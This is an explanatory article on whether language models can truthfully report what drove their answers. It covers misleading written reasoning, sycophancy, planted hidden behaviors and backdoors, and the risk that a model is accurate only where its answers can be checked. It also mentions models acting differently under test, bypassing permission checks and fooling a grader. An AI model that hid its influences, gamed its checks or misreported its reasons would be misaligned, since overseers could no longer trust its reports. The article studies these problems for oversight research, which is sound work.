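CHIVE can also reveal when a model's written reasoning is misleading. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, citing the show's popularity in its reasoning. The show was first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

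### Reading the model's internals did not help

Karvonen and colleagues first used the claims to test tools that read a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third breaks them into labeled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the claim was true, with or without a tool. It could not edit the prompt, because that would have meant running the experiment.

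Opus distinguished true claims about Gemma from false ones with an AUC of 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of them.

The tools usually detected both the edited detail and the behavior, but not the link between them. One tool describes activations in words, and its descriptions explicitly included the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. That tool also made Opus more likely to answer that an edit wouldn't matter, which raised accuracy from 74% to 81% on false claims but lowered it from 73% to 63% on true ones.

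The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests where researchers trained a model to have a secret behavior. In those tests, the secret often appeared in the activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation. When a behavior arises naturally, its cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, which an observer can already see.

### Training on measured outcomes

Karvonen and colleagues then trained two models to judge claims about themselves. Each example gave the model one of its own responses, followed by a claim about an edit, and the model had to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Opus had investigated Qwen3-8B, but Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself, so its improvement can't come from copying a stronger model.

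Both improved substantially on new investigations, including some based on Petri audits, which were not used in training. Training made their reports about themselves roughly as good as the guesses of Opus 4.8, a strong outside reader of the same transcripts, with an AUC within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's.

The models also improved on planted cues, which their training had not targeted. In one test, the user stated an opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. In the other, an exam question came with a cue such as a professor's supposed answer. The model had to say whether removing the cue would change its answer. Each test had 150 cases where it would and 150 where it wouldn't:

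| Source of the answer | User's opinion: influence detected | User's opinion: false alarms | Exam cue: influence detected | Exam cue: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
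| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no, so their answers gave little information about any particular case. After training, the large model was nearly always right when it answered yes. But it still denied that the user's opinion had influenced it in 89% of the cases where that opinion had changed its answer, and its "no" was right only 53% of the time in this balanced test. A different cutoff would help, because the model's internal probabilities separate the cases better than its answers do, but someone who just asks the question doesn't see those probabilities.

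Training the models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. The trained explanations helped weaker observers predict the effects of edits but made stronger observers worse at it. The explanations had become specific and confident, and were often wrong.

### Training the reasoning instead

Another approach is to train a model to write reasoning that reveals what influenced its answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had an observer model read the reasoning and predict the first model's answer to a changed input. They trained the first model toward reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't. When its reasoning didn't disclose a cue's influence, the model rewrote it to do so.

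In one example, a user had eaten a donut that her husband was saving and thought this was fine. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b agreed with her, though it would have said the act was wrong if she had not given her opinion. Before training, its reasoning did not mention her opinion. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view. It was still sycophantic, but an observer could now see this in its reasoning.

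On a set of logic questions, training raised the share of influenced answers that the observer caught from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Training raised accuracy by only about 2 points when the changed input was a related question instead of the same question without a cue. Hase and Potts also found no transfer between the two kinds of training. Even a small change to the cues affected the gains. A combined measure of catches and false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues suggesting that an answer was right, but only from 53% to 57% for cues suggesting that an answer was wrong.

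### Does a model know more about itself than its records show?

A trained model could predict itself well just by learning from the records, as any outsider could. Researchers test for privileged access by giving an outsider the same training:

1. Train model A on records of A's behavior.
2. Train model B on the same records of A's behavior.
3. Ask both about A's behavior in new situations.

If A does better, it may be using information that the records don't contain.

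*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced this test with questions about short responses, such as what the second character would be or whether a number would be even. Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model given the same training, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%. More training data didn't close the gap.

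*Would this change your answer?* cites the same study as finding no privileged access. This seems to contradict the study's title, but the citation concerns only hints, where Binder and colleagues did get a negative result. Llama correctly predicted whether it would give in to a challenge such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o correctly predicted what Llama would do 76.5% of the time. Models also did no better than simple guessing when predicting properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

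Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its response internally and then report the property it was asked about. This could work when the response is a single word but not when it is a story. If they are right, self-prediction would not help much with an agent that writes thousands of tokens before it deletes a file.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, found that Qwen3-8B predicted the effect of hints on its own answers better than Llama-3.1-8B did. They trained both models to say whether removing a hint would change Qwen's answer, and to what. Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Karvonen and colleagues then ran the cross-training test on CHIVE's more varied claims, using Qwen3-8B and an instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. They trained each model on 23,944 examples about itself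 or about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned its general habits, which would take more data when the claims are so varied.

Even a clear advantage wouldn't prove that a model introspects. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the advantage could come from differences between the two models. Qwen can predict what it would answer without a hint by solving the question again, while Llama may make different mistakes. If so, a close relative of Qwen should predict Qwen's answers almost as well as Qwen does. One of Li and colleagues' other experiments fits this explanation. After training, Llama-3-8B scored 77.0 out of 100 at describing what activates particular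 features inside its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. That was about the same as Llama-3.1-8B's own score (76.2) and higher than Qwen3-8B's (70.3).

### When the behavior changes after the records

Training a model to explain its behavior can also change that behavior, so the records used for training may no longer describe the model. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether the explanations go out of date too. They trained Qwen3-8B on fixed records of how it had originally responded to cues, while penalizing changes in its ordinary answers. Some answers changed anyway. Where the old and new behavior implied different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior in 79% of cases with exam hints, 82% with personal disputes and 63% with refusals.

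The trained model and a fresh copy of the original Qwen started out identical, so comparing them gives better evidence of self-knowledge than comparing Qwen with Llama, where a difference between model families could explain the gap. On exam hints, the trained model explained its own current behavior correctly about 88% of the time. The fresh copy, after training on records of that behavior, explained it correctly 78.5% of the time. Changes to the trained model's activations that shifted its answer also tended to shift its explanation in the same direction (correlation 0.89), which suggests that the answer and the explanation use some of the same internal computation.

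The effect disappeared without the penalty. It also disappeared when Guo and colleagues deliberately made 40% or more of the training labels wrong. But labels from Llama worked even though they matched Qwen's original behavior only 53% of the time, so the effect doesn't depend only on how many labels are wrong.

Each of these models learned about a single kind of cue. The method also needs behavior that varies. If a model refuses nearly every harmful request regardless of the user's claimed role, almost every label for removing the role is "no change", and the model learns to give that answer. The same problem arises with rare misbehavior, which investigators most want to know about.

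### Asking about a behavior nobody has seen

Someone has to think of an edit before anyone can make a claim about it. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) start instead from an open question, such as whether anything is unusual about how the model responds. They used models with known hidden behaviors, such as switching to French after a secret code or adding poison to fish recipes. For each model, they used its own training data to train a small add-on that keeps the internal pattern associated with that data active while the model describes itself.

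They asked each model 100 questions, five times each. On average across seven hidden behaviors and one control, at least one of the five answers was correct for 66% of questions, compared with 39% for an earlier method that uses one add-on for all models. The share of answers describing a wrong behavior fell from 59% to 29%.

The reports seem to depend on what the model has learned as well as on the data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the French-switching model at several points in its training. Correct reports were rare until the model had acquired the habit, and then rose above 50%.

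However, the reports often named the right behavior but invented its trigger, such as a greeting in Spanish. This matters for counterfactual claims because a model that correctly says it switches to French but names the wrong trigger will mislead anyone who asks what it would have done without the secret code. An auditor who doesn't already know the hidden behavior can also tell the correct answers from the 29% that are wrong only by testing them.

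### The checks have selective labels too

Researchers could score all these self-reports because they could run the other branch or had planted the behavior themselves. Investigators most need a self-report when neither is possible, for example when the model's weights are no longer available, when the outcome depended on a customer's reply, or when the question is what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested.

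This is the selective labels problem again, except that a report gets its label only if someone can run the branch.

Suppose a company collects 1,000 self-reports. It can check 700 by running the model, and 630 of those (90%) are right. The other 300 could all be wrong or all be right, so overall accuracy is between 63% and 93%. As with the blocked requests, more records of the same kind would not narrow that range.

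To claim 90% accuracy overall, the company, like the manager with the agent log, would have to assume that the unseen cases resemble the seen ones. That assumption is reasonable if a disk failure destroyed the saved states of 300 random tasks. It is much less reasonable if the 300 are the longest tasks, or the ones involving real people, because models may predict themselves worst on those.

Some branches are expensive to run but not impossible. Suppose 200 of the 300 are like this, and the company runs a random 50 of them and finds 35 reports correct. At that rate, about 140 of the 200 reports are correct, and the overall range narrows to between 77% and 87%, or between 74% and 89% after allowing for sampling error. The remaining width comes mostly from the 100 branches that nobody can run.

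### Withholding cases on purpose

For those last cases, which nobody can run, the company can test the model on similar cases that can be run. It keeps that whole kind of case out of the model's training and records the model's answers before running anything. If the model stays accurate on kinds of cases it has never trained on, there is some reason to expect it to be accurate on the cases nobody can run.

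Suppose the company does this with 100 of its 700 checkable reports, choosing the longest tasks because the 300 uncheckable ones are longer still. If 70 of the 100 are right, then 70% is a better guess for the 300 than 90%, and overall accuracy would be about 84%. If accuracy on the 300 could be up to 20 points higher or lower than 70%, overall accuracy would be between 78% and 90%.

The 20 points are an assumption, but published results suggest that a gap of that size is realistic. The trained Qwen3-8B was right about 87% of the time for the user's opinion and 65% for exam cues, though its training included neither kind of planted cue. Hase and Potts's results on cues for and against an answer show that even similar-looking cases can differ a lot. A single withheld group is therefore weak support. It would be better to withhold several groups, each less like the training cases than the last,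 and see how quickly accuracy falls.

### A model that can tell which answers count

Testing a model on withheld cases works only if the model treats them like the cases nobody can check. Training directly rewards accurate answers only where someone has run the branch. A model could therefore learn to give accurate answers about edits to a prompt and reassuring ones about everything else. It would then score 90% on the checkable reports even if all 300 others were wrong, and its accuracy across all the reports would be 63%.

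This could happen without a plan to deceive, because a model may simply have learned different habits for questions as different as "Would your answer change if we renamed the parameters?" and "Would you have done this if you had been sure nobody was watching?" But a model that did want to hide something could use the same difference, much as a model that recognizes a test can behave well only during the test. Guo and colleagues leave open whether a model that had learned to deceive would still explain itself accurately. Li and colleagues warn that better self-knowledge could make a model better at deception, and say that in high-stakes cases people must always check self-reports with more rigorous methods.

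The company can test for part of this problem by mixing withheld questions with truly uncheckable ones and seeing whether a model can tell them apart. If the model can, its accuracy on the withheld questions is weak evidence of its accuracy on the uncheckable ones. If it can't, it is unlikely to be answering the two kinds differently on purpose, but its accuracy could still differ because the same answer may be true of one branch and false of another.

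### The case for checkable questions as a proxy

Karvonen and colleagues accept that doing well on their test is useless in itself, because anyone who can sample the model could run the edit instead. They defend the test as a proxy for cases where nothing else can check the answer. Tools for explaining models are most needed in those cases, but no test can score them there directly, so the next best option is to ask questions of the same form whose answers are known. A tool that does better on these questions may be more reliable elsewhere, and they consider failure a bad sign for harder cases.

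The second half of this defense is more convincing than the first, but it assumes that the uncheckable cases are at least as hard as the checkable ones. If the company made the same assumption about its 300 reports, their accuracy could be no higher than 90%, and the overall range would be 63% to 90%. The assumption lowers the upper bound without raising the lower bound, so success on checkable questions can't establish that the other answers are accurate.

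The assumption may not always hold. In a blog post on *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen and colleagues note that most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. In its reports on new models, Anthropic uses the tools to study more complex behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent such behavior more distinctly, which would make it easier to detect.

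The reports also tend to include claims about what a model believed, such as that it saw bypassing a permission check as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a belief is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check without it, which is a counterfactual claim. They advise treating the tools' output as only "suggestive evidence" about causes until the tools do better on checkable claims.

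The proxy also covers only factors that someone can change by editing a prompt, and its main version favors behavior with a clear cause. For Gemma, filters for quality and balance reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294. The main results held without the filters, so the filtering doesn't seem to have created them. The same 4,714 prompts produced 1,497 usable claims about Qwen3-8B but only 1,076 about the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, because more capable models had fewer oddities with a clear cause. Tests of this kind may cover less of what the strongest models do.
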